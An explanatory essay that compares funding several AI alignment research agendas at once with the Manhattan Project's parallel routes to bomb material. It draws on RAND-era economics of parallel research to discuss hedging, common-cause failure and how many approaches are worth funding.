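# Funding several alignment agendas at once: the Manhattan Project's parallel routes to bomb material as a model

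## Bomb material, alignment agendas and the idea of a hedge

The Manhattan Project was the United States programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Much of its work went into producing the explosive material. From 1942 its managers funded several production methods at once, because nobody knew which would succeed by the end of the war. People who fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence seem to face a similar choice. Researchers have proposed several quite different ways to make AI systems behave as intended, but none is guaranteed to work for systems much more capable than today's. Funders have to decide whether to back the most promising one or pay for several at once, as the wartime managers did.

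In writing about AI, "Manhattan Project" often means a very large effort. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (van Merwijk, 2022), for instance, describes a scenario with dozens of leading AI scientists and a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The comparison here is only to the wartime programme's practice of running competing production methods side by side.

### Two materials for a bomb

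A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron hits a nucleus, the nucleus breaks in two and releases energy and, usually, two more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. With enough of the right material in one place, called a critical mass, this chain reaction grows fast enough to explode. By 1941 physicists had two candidate materials, uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The number is the total of protons and neutrons in the nucleus. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes.

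Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, so a bomb maker has to separate the two isotopes. Because they are chemically identical (Gosling, 2010, *The Manhattan Project*), separation has to rely on their tiny difference in mass, which is three neutrons.

The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth quantified the difficulty of separating uranium isotopes in the official report of 1945, in the chapter *General Discussion Of The Separation Of Isotopes*. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 to about 140 of uranium-238. Material that is 90 per cent uranium-235 has nine to one, so the ratio has to rise by a factor of 9 × 140, or about 1,260. One method is to let a little uranium hexafluoride, the one obviously suitable gas that contains uranium, leak through a porous barrier. The lighter molecules move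 slightly faster on average, so they get through slightly more often. The molecular weights are 349 and 352, so one pass can raise the ratio by a factor of at most the square root of 352/349, or about 1.0043. Even at that ideal rate, a 1,260-fold increase takes about 1,660 passes. The speeds of the two kinds of molecule also overlap almost completely, with more than 49 per cent of the light molecules moving as slowly as the slower half of the heavy ones.

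Plutonium-239 poses a different problem because it does not occur in nature in usable amounts. It has to be made in a nuclear reactor (then called a "pile"), where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Uranium-238 is the common isotope and cannot serve as bomb material itself. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, they can be separated chemically. The chemist Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium in early 1941 and had shown by May of that year that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to fission.

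Plutonium was still a risky choice. In early 1942 nobody had run a reactor, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago didn't achieve the first self-sustaining chain reaction until that December. The chemistry was also new. The Chicago laboratory studied twelve separation processes, according to Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, and the material was so radioactive that operators had to run the finished plant by remote control. Plutonium also made the bomb itself harder to design. Another isotope, plutonium-240, forms alongside the isotope needed for the bomb. It is practically impossible to remove and tends to start the chain reaction too early. Designers therefore had to crush the plutonium inwards with explosives, whereas a uranium bomb could fire one piece of uranium at another.

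The two materials were hard to produce for different reasons, so an obstacle that stopped one would not necessarily have stopped the other. Uranium-235 required enormous amounts of labour and money for a fairly well-understood purpose, while plutonium required machines and chemistry that did not yet exist.

### The routes

Here, a route is one way of producing bomb material. The first four routes below enrich uranium, meaning they raise its share of uranium-235.

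- Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope more sharply, so that two collectors catch two streams.
- Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers, over and over in a long cascade, with the slight gain per pass described above.
- Liquid thermal diffusion fills the gap between a hot inner pipe and a cold outer pipe with liquid hexafluoride; the lighter isotope gathers near the hot wall and drifts to the top.
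- The centrifuge spins the gas in a tall cylinder, where the heavier molecules crowd towards the wall and leave the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235.
- Plutonium production irradiates uranium in a reactor and then extracts the plutonium chemically.

Experts disagreed about which route was best. Many American scientists in 1940 favoured the centrifuge, and it received much of the early money. In July 1941 a British group, the MAUD Committee, dismissed the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation, thermal diffusion and plutonium, and called for gaseous diffusion on a massive scale. Electromagnetic separation looked impractical at the time, because a single laboratory instrument could separate the isotopes almost completely but would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. When American officials reviewed the programme in May 1942, they found no front runner, according to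 the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*. Electromagnetic separation eventually did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, which the MAUD Committee had also dismissed.

Paying for several routes made sense because only one of them had to succeed. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) draws the requirements for the bomb as a tree. Some branching points require every item, such as the basic physics, a major political commitment and a bomb programme, while others require at least one. The choice of material required only one, since either uranium-235 or plutonium would do, and any one working method of enrichment was enough for uranium-235. Thermal diffusion is an awkward case because it could not enrich uranium all the way to weapons grade. It helped only once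 the managers used it as a first stage for the other plants, and Ord says that strictly it should not appear in the tree as an alternative.

The parallel routes protected the project only against the failure of individual routes. If a chain reaction fast enough for an explosion had turned out to be physically impossible, all five would have produced metal that was useless for a bomb. A single fact that makes several approaches fail together is called a common cause, and adding a sixth route would not have protected against this one.

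The managers could also tell whether a route had worked. Smyth's chapter lists the measures: how much a process raises the share of uranium-235, how much it yields, how much material it ties up inside the plant, and how long it takes to reach steady running. Routes that did well on one measure often did badly on another. But the composition of a uranium sample from any of the enrichment plants could be checked with a mass spectrograph, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass.

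### Alignment and its agendas

Alignment means making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, without harmful behaviour. Writers emphasise different parts of that definition. Dung's *Values in science and AI alignment research* describes the empirical part of the field as, roughly, the study of how to design AI systems in line with human goals. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) stresses preventing harm, especially catastrophic harm from highly capable systems. The two usually go together, but a system that faithfully serves a malicious user meets the first description and fails the second. This difference matters for hedging because one approach can replace another only if both aim at the same result.

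An agenda is a line of alignment research with its own idea of what makes AI systems safe and how to get there. A technique is smaller, a particular method that an agenda develops or relies on. Dung and Mai reviewed seven techniques:

- Learning from human feedback has people judge a model's outputs, trains a second model to predict those judgements, and uses its scores to steer the first model towards outputs that people approve of.
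- Learning from AI feedback gives much or all of the judging to an AI system, which follows a set of principles that people have written down.
- Debate has AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge and rewards the winner, on the assumption that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model on the error-prone judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will end up better at the task than its supervisor.
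- Iterated amplification has a person break a hard task into easier pieces for weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats.
- Representation engineering looks inside a model for the patterns of activity that go with concepts such as honesty, and changes them to change the model's behaviour.
- Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would replace systems that pursue goals with one that only explains observations and answers questions, stating how uncertain it is.

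All five routes ended in metal for a bomb, but it is not obvious that the alignment agendas are all attempts at one task. Human feedback supplies a training signal and is already standard in many language models. Debate, weak-to-strong generalization and iterated amplification address the problem of how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot judge, which human feedback leaves open. Representation engineering can be applied to a model after its main training. Scientist AI would be a new kind of system, and its long-term plan involves training the main parts from scratch.

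### What makes a strategy parallel

*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) considers a manager who has several approaches to an objective and cannot tell early on which is best. In the definitions Lenfle quotes from it, a parallel strategy pursues two or more distinct approaches to a single task at the same time, "when successful completion of any one would satisfy the task requirements". A sequential strategy commits to "the best evident approach" and turns to another "only if the first proves unsuccessful". The wartime bomb programme has been a stock example of a parallel strategy since at least 1959, when the economist Richard Nelson used it in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force.

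By Abernathy and Rosenbloom's definition, a strategy is parallel only if the success of any one approach would be enough. Suppose two crews build a bridge from opposite banks of a river. They work in parallel in the everyday sense, but if one crew fails, the other's work is wasted. If each crew instead builds a whole bridge, the strategy is parallel in Abernathy and Rosenbloom's sense. The second bridge is then a hedge, which means spending on an approach that may prove unnecessary so that the failure of another is not fatal.

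Abernathy and Rosenbloom saw benefits in parallel work beyond the hedge. It gives a manager better information for a later choice and keeps options open. It may also spur the teams to compete and leave the organization with broader skills. Some of these benefits remain when the "any one" clause does not hold. A funder could learn a good deal from funding debate and representation engineering side by side even if neither could make a system safe without the other. But the funder would not be protected against the failure of either.

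Parallel routes are a hedge if any one of them would be enough. The routes to bomb material met this condition almost exactly, with thermal diffusion as the exception. For alignment agendas to meet it, a fully successful debate procedure, for example, would have to make representation engineering unnecessary. If debate supplies good training and representation engineering catches what the training missed, the two look more like parts of one job, both of which are needed.

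Even where the clause holds, the hedge helps only under certain conditions. Funders need a success criterion, an agreed test that shows whether an approach has worked and lets them compare approaches. Without one, they may have a working agenda and not know it, or trust one that does not work. The agendas must not share a cause of failure. There must also be enough money, capable researchers and time to support a second agenda without leaving the first short.

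There are three views on how to fund alignment. One is to spread the money across several agendas, as the Americans did with isotope separation. Ord reports that they tried every method in parallel to raise the odds that one would work. Another is to agree on the problem first. Van Merwijk argued in 2022 that even very large sums would not be enough while scientists lacked a common understanding of the problem, and *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026) questions whether alignment is a problem that people can clearly turn into definite tests. The third, which Dung and Mai defend, is to use the techniques together as layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail at once.

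## How the Manhattan Project ran its routes, 1942 to 1945

Two administrators made most of the early choices between routes. Vannevar Bush directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency in charge of American war research, and the chemist James Conant represented him on the bomb project. In December 1941 they divided the work among three scientists. Harold Urey at Columbia University took gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley took electromagnetic separation, and Arthur Compton, who soon gathered his groups in Chicago, took the physics of the chain reaction. They also let Compton look into making plutonium, but only "as an afterthought", according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

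In January 1942 the group estimated when each method would produce results, and Smyth calls the forecasts no more than guesses. Lawrence soon made enriched samples with a converted cyclotron, a machine for accelerating charged particles, and in March Bush told President Roosevelt that the method might be a short cut to a bomb in 1944. Urey's two methods were going badly. A centrifuge plant looked likely to need tens of thousands of machines, and nobody could yet make a corrosion-proof barrier for gaseous diffusion, according to the Department of Energy's *More Uranium Research*. Philip Abelson was still working on liquid thermal diffusion for the Navy, with little success, and had lost all contact with the main programme.

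### The choices of 1942

On 14 May 1942 Conant wrote to Bush that five methods looked equally promising and would all soon need expensive pilot plants. He warned that discarding one, two or three of them now might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously", because they could still differ by six months or a year in how long they took to reach production.

According to Smyth's account, three of the five methods separated uranium, namely the centrifuge, diffusion and the electromagnetic method. The other two were reactors for making plutonium. One used graphite as its moderator, the substance that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei, and the other used heavy water, in which a heavier isotope replaces ordinary hydrogen. Conant estimated that taking all five to production would cost 500 million dollars. The letter dates from May, since Smyth summarizes a memorandum with the same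 content and dates it 14 May, while Conant's memorandum of 1 April was about heavy water. Lenfle, who quotes the letter, dates it to May in one place and to April in another, and mistakenly takes all five methods to be ways of separating uranium.

He met the section leaders on 23 May. By then they were counting the reactor as a single method, which made four methods in all. They could not tell which was ahead, so they recommended taking all four to pilot plants and full production planning.

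Conant reached this view reluctantly. Hershberg writes in *Conant & the Bomb* that the alternative was to pick one method and perhaps get no bomb at all. Conant also admitted to Bush that scientists whose method was rejected might take their case to the country's top physicists, or to the public. But his main reason was that several methods now seemed likely to work, so the Germans, who had started in 1939 with the same facts, would probably get one to work too. They might be a year ahead, and a delay of three months might be fatal. The better the routes looked, the more urgent it became to fund all of them, because Conant worried less about total failure than about coming second. He added that if the military thought a dozen or two bombs would merely supplement its other weapons, there was much less need to commit heavily.

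Bush and Conant submitted their plan on 13 June. They called it unsafe to rely on one method in such a new field. They also warned that the programme would take scientists and scarce materials from other war work, and proposed to begin with the parts that would interfere least. Roosevelt approved the plan four days later, after asking whether Bush had the money.

The Army took over construction that summer, and in September General Leslie Groves took command of the project. A few weeks later he asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an answer like "within twenty-five or fifty per cent", but they told him their estimate was right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. Lenfle also quotes his rule for choosing between methods, which was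 to build both if one was good and another promising, because time mattered more than money.

Even so, four full-scale programmes were more than the project could easily support. Lawrence's method was ahead by the autumn, and the S-1 Executive Committee, the scientists who advised Bush, considered backing it alone. Conant talked them out of it, according to Gosling. The centrifuge was doing worst. Severe vibration kept causing parts of Westinghouse's test model to fail, and on 26 October Conant told Bush that the centrifuge was the weakest method and could be dropped. Its supporters tried repeatedly to revive it.

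Conant had doubts about plutonium as well. Nobody had made a visible quantity of it when the planning began, and in November he received conflicting estimates of how pure it would have to be. Compton wrote to him that now was the time for faith. "It isn't faith we need now, Arthur," Conant answered. "It's works." DuPont, the chemical company Groves wanted as the builder, thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely.

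On 12 November, Groves's superiors on the Military Policy Committee cancelled the centrifuge and moved gaseous diffusion, the reactor and the electromagnetic method to full scale without pilot plants. Two days later the S-1 Executive Committee agreed, and ranked gaseous diffusion below the electromagnetic plant and the first reactor.

Groves then asked for one more review, by Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three men from DuPont. They spent two weeks travelling between the laboratories and reversed the ranking. Lewis's committee put gaseous diffusion first, although the Columbia group had not yet produced any uranium-235 with it. The committee wanted only a small electromagnetic plant because it did not believe Lawrence could produce enough to matter in the war. Conant disagreed, because a diffusion plant would produce nothing until all of it was running, whereas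 the electromagnetic method might, if all went well, yield enough for a bomb in 1944. He and the committee agreed on a compromise on 10 December, and Gosling records that Roosevelt approved it on 28 December 1942: full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and plutonium, the compromise electromagnetic plant, and plants for heavy water in case graphite proved unsatisfactory.

Over seven months, the experts went from having no favourite to preferring Lawrence's method, and then to preferring gaseous diffusion. A manager who funded only the current favourite would have chosen a different method depending on the month.

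The managers hedged inside the plutonium route too. In late 1942 DuPont's engineers compared four options for cooling and moderating the production reactors, and ranked helium first and ordinary water last. Then measurements by Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, showed that a reactor would have more neutrons to spare than expected, and by the end of February 1943 DuPont had switched to water. Meanwhile, the chemists kept working on four ways of extracting plutonium. When DuPont had to choose in May 1943, two were so close that even Glenn Seaborg, who led the work, could find little to distinguish them. The pilot plant later showed that the runner-up, unlike the winner, suited one of the later steps. The chemists used a third method for the final purification. Gosling gives this history, which shows that the chemists combined rival processes much as the uranium plants later did.

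### What each route cost

Ord puts the cost of the whole programme up to the end of August 1945 at 1.83 billion dollars and breaks it down by plant. The first three plants below were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford is in Washington State.

| Route | Plant | Share of cost | Part in the production of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | K-25 | 26% | Middle stage of enrichment |
| Electromagnetic separation | Y-12 | 24% | Last stage of enrichment |
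| Liquid thermal diffusion | S-50 | 1% | First stage of enrichment |
| Plutonium production | Hanford | 20% | Plutonium for the implosion bomb |
| Heavy water, as a spare moderator | Several plants | 1% | None at Hanford, which used graphite |

A pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, called X-10, took another 1 per cent. The four main plants together come to 71 per cent, or about 1.3 billion dollars, more than two and a half times what Conant estimated in May 1942 for five methods.

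Most of the money went on buildings and machinery. The scientific work, including the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, made up only 8 per cent of the cost, though Ord points out that this understates its difficulty, since scientists were scarcer than money. Construction made up about 89 per cent of the cost of K-25. The project could therefore keep researching several methods in the laboratory for little money, and the large expense came from the decision in late 1942 to build three of them at full size before any had been shown to work. Uranium-235 was also much more expensive than plutonium. The uranium bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb, and the uranium plants produced fewer bombs.

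### The crisis of 1944

Builders broke ground for Y-12 in February 1943, while Lawrence's laboratory was still changing the design. The plant consisted of large rings of magnets and vacuum tanks, known as racetracks. The magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. In March the planners added a second set of racetracks to further enrich the output of the first.

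That July Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12. In late summer he also scaled back his plans for K-25, whose barrier was still not good enough. The builders would leave out the upper part of the cascade, which was the most troublesome. K-25 would enrich uranium to about 50 per cent, and Y-12 would finish the enrichment.

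Y-12 then began to break down. Between October and December 1943 tanks leaked and moved out of line, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the first racetrack's magnets. Groves arrived on 15 December and shut the racetrack down. The second racetrack started in January and did little better. By the end of February Y-12 had made about 200 grams of material that was 12 per cent uranium-235, enough for samples and a first run of the second stage but far short of a bomb. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The second stage had opened in March and needed a complete redesign. Engineers also had to alter Y-12's first stage to accept uranium from K-25, which they now knew would at first be only very slightly enriched. By the summer even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion since 1941, had given up on it. On 4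 July Groves set Lawrence to work on an entirely new type of separator, which Gosling describes as a gamble, though perhaps a smaller one than relying on the existing racetracks.

Los Alamos worked on two fission bomb designs: the gun, which fires one piece of material at another, and implosion, which crushes the material inwards. The gun had first priority because designers knew a great deal about guns. They worked mostly on a plutonium version, since a uranium version would then need only minor changes. Oppenheimer gave implosion to a small group as a backup. A still smaller group studied a hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

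In April 1944 the first plutonium from the X-10 reactor reached Los Alamos. Its atoms split spontaneously, without being hit by a neutron, about five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a cyclotron. In a gun-type bomb, the chain reaction would therefore start too early and the bomb would fizzle. The scientists kept measuring until July and got the same answer, so the project abandoned the plutonium gun. Lenfle says, in substance, that the project then had plutonium but no bomb that could use it, and still lacked material for the gun design.

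Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory in two weeks and put most of its people on implosion. Some of his staff doubted that it could work, because it required a perfectly symmetrical inward collapse, which nobody had ever produced. He hedged this decision too. On 18 July he wrote to Groves that the team should wind down the plutonium gun so that, for the next month, they could resume work on it with a delay of no more than a month.

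Ord thinks the managers may have been lucky to learn so late that plutonium would need implosion. Had they known in 1942, they might have given up the whole route as too difficult. By 1944 Hanford was well under way, and a small team had been thinking about implosion for more than a year.

### Three enrichment plants in series

Y-12 got help from thermal diffusion, the method that the managers had left to the Navy. Bush and Conant received reports of Abelson's work on it in 1942 and concluded that it would take too long to be useful. A review in early 1943 found it worth expanding but not a replacement for gaseous diffusion. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that thermal diffusion might do just the first part of the enrichment and supply the other plants. Gosling dates Oppenheimer's letter to late April, but Groves remembered June in his memoir, which Isegoria's *The basic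 apparatus is a column* (2025) excerpts.

Thermal diffusion used far too much steam to serve as the complete process. Groves estimated that a plant to do the whole job would have cost two or three billion dollars, more than the entire programme. But it was cheap as a first step, and the nearly finished power station for K-25 could supply the steam. Groves gave the contractor ninety days from 27 September to bring S-50 into operation. The plant was to have 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's plant, and Groves told the builders to copy the Navy's columns as exactly as they could. A third of the plant was complete sixty-nine days after construction began.

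Groves could not explain why nobody had thought a year earlier of using thermal diffusion to partly enrich uranium for the other processes, except that when his staff first studied it, they were looking for a single process that would make the final product.

Slightly enriched feed helped so much because an electromagnetic plant can put only a limited amount of uranium through its beams in a day, and collects some fraction of the uranium-235 in that uranium. Suppose the limit is 1,000 grams a day. At the natural share of 0.7 per cent, the feed contains 7 grams of uranium-235. If an earlier plant has raised the share to 1.4 per cent, it contains 14 grams. The electromagnetic plant then collects twice as much with the same magnets, electricity and operators, and the product is richer. Even an increase from 0.7 to 0.84 per cent would raise output by a fifth.

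The first steps of enrichment also remove most of the bulk. At the natural ratio of one to 140, a plant that lost nothing would have to handle about 141 kilograms of uranium to obtain one kilogram of uranium-235. Once the ratio has doubled to one to 70, the next plant has to handle only 71 kilograms. In gaseous diffusion, that doubling takes only about 160 of the roughly 1,660 ideal passes, so a process that can do no more than the first tenth of the separation still halves the load on the plants after it.

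When K-25 started in January 1945 and S-50 began producing early that year, both at first sent their output directly to Y-12. In February the production committee worked out that the best sequence would be S-50, then K-25, then Y-12, and K-25's performance in April confirmed it. S-50 was quick to build but could not enrich uranium far, so it went first. Y-12 worked well even at high purity but cost the most per unit of enrichment, so it made sense to use it last, when the least material was left. Engineers could change the order because each plant took in and produced the same substance.

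Gosling's dates suggest that the managers began combining methods in 1943. Y-12 was a two-stage plant from March of that year, and Groves made K-25 a supplier to Y-12 that summer. Lenfle places the change later, describing the project as a pure race between methods until the crisis of mid-1944. The crisis added S-50, and with it the idea that a method too weak to compete could still be useful.

Combining the uranium routes made them all depend on Y-12. In December 1942 K-25 and Y-12 were alternatives, and either was supposed to produce bomb material alone. Once the builders had left out the top of K-25, only Y-12 could enrich uranium to bomb grade. If S-50 or K-25 had failed, Y-12 could have carried on more slowly with natural uranium, but if Y-12 had failed, no plant could have finished enriching the output of the other two. The managers accepted that risk in return for higher output, and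 they still had the plutonium route if Y-12 failed.

### The bombs of 1945

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, used the implosion design and plutonium, which had been Compton's afterthought. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August used the same design and material. The Hiroshima bomb of 6 August used the gun design and enriched uranium from Oak Ridge. Nobody tested it beforehand because the designers were confident in the gun. Of the four methods under consideration in May 1942, only the centrifuge contributed nothing.

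The centrifuge later turned out to be the best way to enrich uranium. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got it to work, and it became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods, according to Ord. The decisive changes were fairly minor and used existing engineering techniques. Ord thinks the wartime teams committed too early to one basic design and then tried only small adjustments to it. If so, the centrifuge failed during the war partly because its designers tried too few different approaches.

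Conant can hardly be blamed for dropping the centrifuge. His rule was to keep every method until it had clearly become inferior, and in October 1942 the centrifuge had. But funding several approaches at the start protects against a wrong first guess only while the funding lasts. When managers cut the list, they have to judge again, and here they cut the method with the best long-term prospects because the evidence at the time pointed against it.

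Germany shows what could happen to a programme that ruled out a route by mistake. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and concluded that it would not work as a moderator, which left them with heavy water. The world's main heavy-water plant was in German-occupied Norway, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged it and destroyed its stocks. British scientists had made the same mistake about graphite, but the Americans corrected them. The American managers relied on graphite, partly because almost no heavy water was available, and spent 1 per cent of the budget on heavy water as a backup.

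Germany's reliance on a single moderator was only one of several reasons its project failed. German scientists mostly arranged their reactors in inefficient layers and did not try the better lattice arrangement until February 1945. The evidence suggests that they never considered a uranium bomb that worked with fast neutrons, the only kind that explodes properly. The Nazi government had driven out many Jewish scientists, and it never gave the project more than moderate support. Even with good graphite measurements, Germany would probably not have had a bomb by 1945.

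### Insurance or speed?

Lenfle writes that linking the enrichment plants "very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb", and he attributes the project's success to pursuing both bomb designs to the end.

A commenter on van Merwijk's post, on the forum LessWrong, thinks the extra routes were meant only to save time. On this view, the date of a uranium bomb depended on two unknowns, how much uranium-235 it needed and how fast a plant could separate it. Electromagnetic separation "basically worked as designed", so a uranium bomb was almost certain to arrive eventually. Reactors, plutonium and implosion were gambles on getting a bomb sooner, and gaseous diffusion took so long to develop that it saved no time.

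The commenter is right about the physics. Lawrence was making enriched samples by early 1942, and nothing in the official histories suggests that his method could never have supplied a bomb. The S-1 Executive Committee considered something close to relying on it alone that autumn.

But Y-12 did not work as designed. It ran months late, the magnets in its first racetrack had to go back to the manufacturer for repair, and its second stage needed a new design. More racetracks would have been only a limited help, because copies of a machine tend to share its faults, and the second racetrack had electrical failures much like the first. The claim about gaseous diffusion is also wrong, since K-25 was supplying Y-12 from January 1945, seven months before Hiroshima.

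Lawrence argued in 1944 that Y-12 was the only possible way to a bomb by 1945, but he was asking for money to expand it. Groves, who had no favourite to promote, concluded that he needed a combination of methods. A programme devoted to Y-12 alone could have given Lawrence the quarter of the budget that went to K-25, but the builders were held up by shortages of electronic tubes, generators and skilled workers, not by a lack of money. As a rough illustration, if better feed doubled Y-12's output over those last seven months, the plant would have needed another seven months to make the same amount from natural uranium, and the Hiroshima bomb would have been ready around March 1946. The true delay may have been shorter or longer, but on enrichment the evidence supports the commenter's general view. The additional plants sped up a slow method rather than rescuing one that was bound to fail.

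This weakens Lenfle's argument as it applies to uranium. Even if uranium enrichment had failed completely, the plutonium device would still have gone off on 16 July. His argument is much stronger for implosion. The plutonium gun failed because of an isotope that nobody could practically remove, so more time would not have helped. Without implosion, the project would have spent a fifth of its budget at Hanford on metal that nobody could use in a bomb. Implosion was the backup, and until the summer of 1944 a small group worked on it in a laboratory that took 4 per cent of the total budget.

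The value of the rest of the hedge depends on the deadline. Conant's deadline was a German bomb, and Gosling writes that the Germans were little nearer to one at the end of the war than at the beginning. Any single route that worked would have beaten them, but the Allies did not know this until 1944. The commenter's deadline is the end of the war in Europe, and by that standard the project failed even with all its routes, since Germany surrendered in May 1945. Another commenter objected that the right test was whether the Americans got the bomb before an Axis power did. Groves wanted a bomb in time for use in the war, whenever it ended, so a plant that succeeded a year too late would have been useless to him.

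## When several approaches at once beat one after another

Economists developed the theory of parallel research while studying aircraft and missiles. In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation studied how the US Air Force ran its weapons research and thought it planned too much from the centre. They objected in particular to specifying a complete system before development began. They argued that with so much uncertainty, avoiding duplication was not necessarily a virtue. Lenfle traces the idea of parallel projects back to this work.

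*Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions* (Klein and Meckling, 1958) turned the criticism into advice. A manager should start on a course that still allows many finished products and narrow the choice as development goes on, rather than choose among them at the start. *Dealing with uncertainty in complex projects* (Brady, Davies and Nightingale, 2012) notes that the article was long overlooked, but suggests that its ideas still suit complex and uncertain projects.

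### How soon managers find out

Narrowing the choice works only if managers learn something useful before they have spent most of the money. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, used about fifty case studies of military projects, and a few civilian ones, to find out whether they do. If a system costs 100 million dollars to develop and managers have to spend all of it to learn whether the system is any good, they may as well pick the design that looks best at the start. If they can learn most of this for 15 or 20 million, they can start several designs and drop the bad ones early. Klein compared this to solving a crime by eliminating suspects.

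He found that early tests were usually worth having. A preliminary model of a jet engine cost 5 to 15 million dollars, while full development could cost more than 150 million, and testing the model predicted the engine's performance much better than a design study did. At 10 million each, five such models would cost no more than a third of one full development. First plans were a poor guide, since only three of 24 weapon projects ended up with the engine their planners had first chosen.

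Klein's statistical evidence was more limited than his case studies. He had 35 estimates of completion dates from eight missile programmes, and their accuracy improved at a roughly steady rate. In one programme, accuracy fell before it improved.

In a comment published with the paper, the economist Frederic Scherer objected that managers learn different things at different times. In the weapons programmes he had studied, engineers found out early whether a design was feasible, and their estimates of time and cost improved steadily. But they often didn't learn how reliable or useful a weapon was until near the end.

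Klein's own cases support Scherer on reliability. In ten of the dozen radar programmes Klein examined, the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. He thought making radars reliable had probably cost more than solving all their other problems combined. A manager who narrows the list of designs early may therefore keep those that are easiest to get working and lose those that would have been most reliable. Alignment also aims for reliable behaviour, so promising early results may not help much in deciding which agendas to drop.

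Nelson thought parallel work was most clearly justified when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. He advised managers to start several projects in the cheap early stages and drop some as their estimates improved. His example, the atomic bomb, only partly fits this advice, because the wartime managers built full-size plants for three routes before they knew which would work.

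### Nelson's fighter plane

Nelson's 1961 version of his argument includes a worked example, which Scherer retells in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several possible designs, each with a 0.4 chance of being good. Building and flying a prototype costs 10 million dollars, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. Finishing the design then requires another 50 million dollars and 20 months if it is good, or 100 million dollars and 50 months if it is poor. The Air Force finishes one good design if it finds any, and otherwise finishes a poor one.

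The averages below follow from those figures. The last column adds Nelson's price for delay, one million dollars for every month the project takes.

| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Average cost | Average time | Average cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | 0.64 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
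| 3 | 0.78 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | 0.87 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. The second costs 10 million dollars but raises the chance of a good design by 24 percentage points. A good design saves 50 million, so the second prototype saves 12 million on average. A third saves only about 7 million in development costs, which is less than it costs to build, so it is worth building only because it also saves about four months.

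Scherer points out that Nelson left out an obvious alternative, in which the Air Force builds one prototype and tries another only if the first design is poor. With up to three tries, this costs 80.4 million dollars on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. By the same arithmetic, three tries in turn beat two prototypes at once only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Scherer also thinks delay should be measured by the benefit people lose while they wait, rather than by a fixed price per month, so the more valuable the result, the stronger the case for working in parallel.

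In this example the Air Force always gets its fighter, and the extra prototypes only protect it against an expensive choice. But an approach to producing bomb material or aligning an AI system might fail completely, so the important figure is the chance that at least one approach works.

### The chance that at least one works

*Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) starts by assuming that every approach costs the same and has the same chance of success, p. It also assumes that one success is enough to solve the problem, and that whether one approach succeeds does not change the chances of the others.

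Each approach then fails with probability 1 − p. Because the failures are independent, the chance that two approaches both fail is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case at least one succeeds, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.4, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 0.40 with one approach, 0.64 with two, 0.78 with three and 0.87 with four. The second approach adds 0.24, the third 0.14 and the fourth 0.09. An extra approach helps only if all the earlier ones fail, which becomes less likely with each approach added.

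According to Lenfle, RAND's researchers concluded that the value of extra trials falls quickly beyond three or four. The calculation shows why, but the number also depends on what success is worth. On Scherer's first approximation, a manager should keep adding approaches as long as the next one costs less than the value of success multiplied by the extra chance of achieving it. If success is worth ten times the cost of one approach, the third approach is worth 1.44 times its cost and the fourth only 0.86 times, so the manager should stop at three. If success is worth a hundred times the cost, the manager should fund eight.

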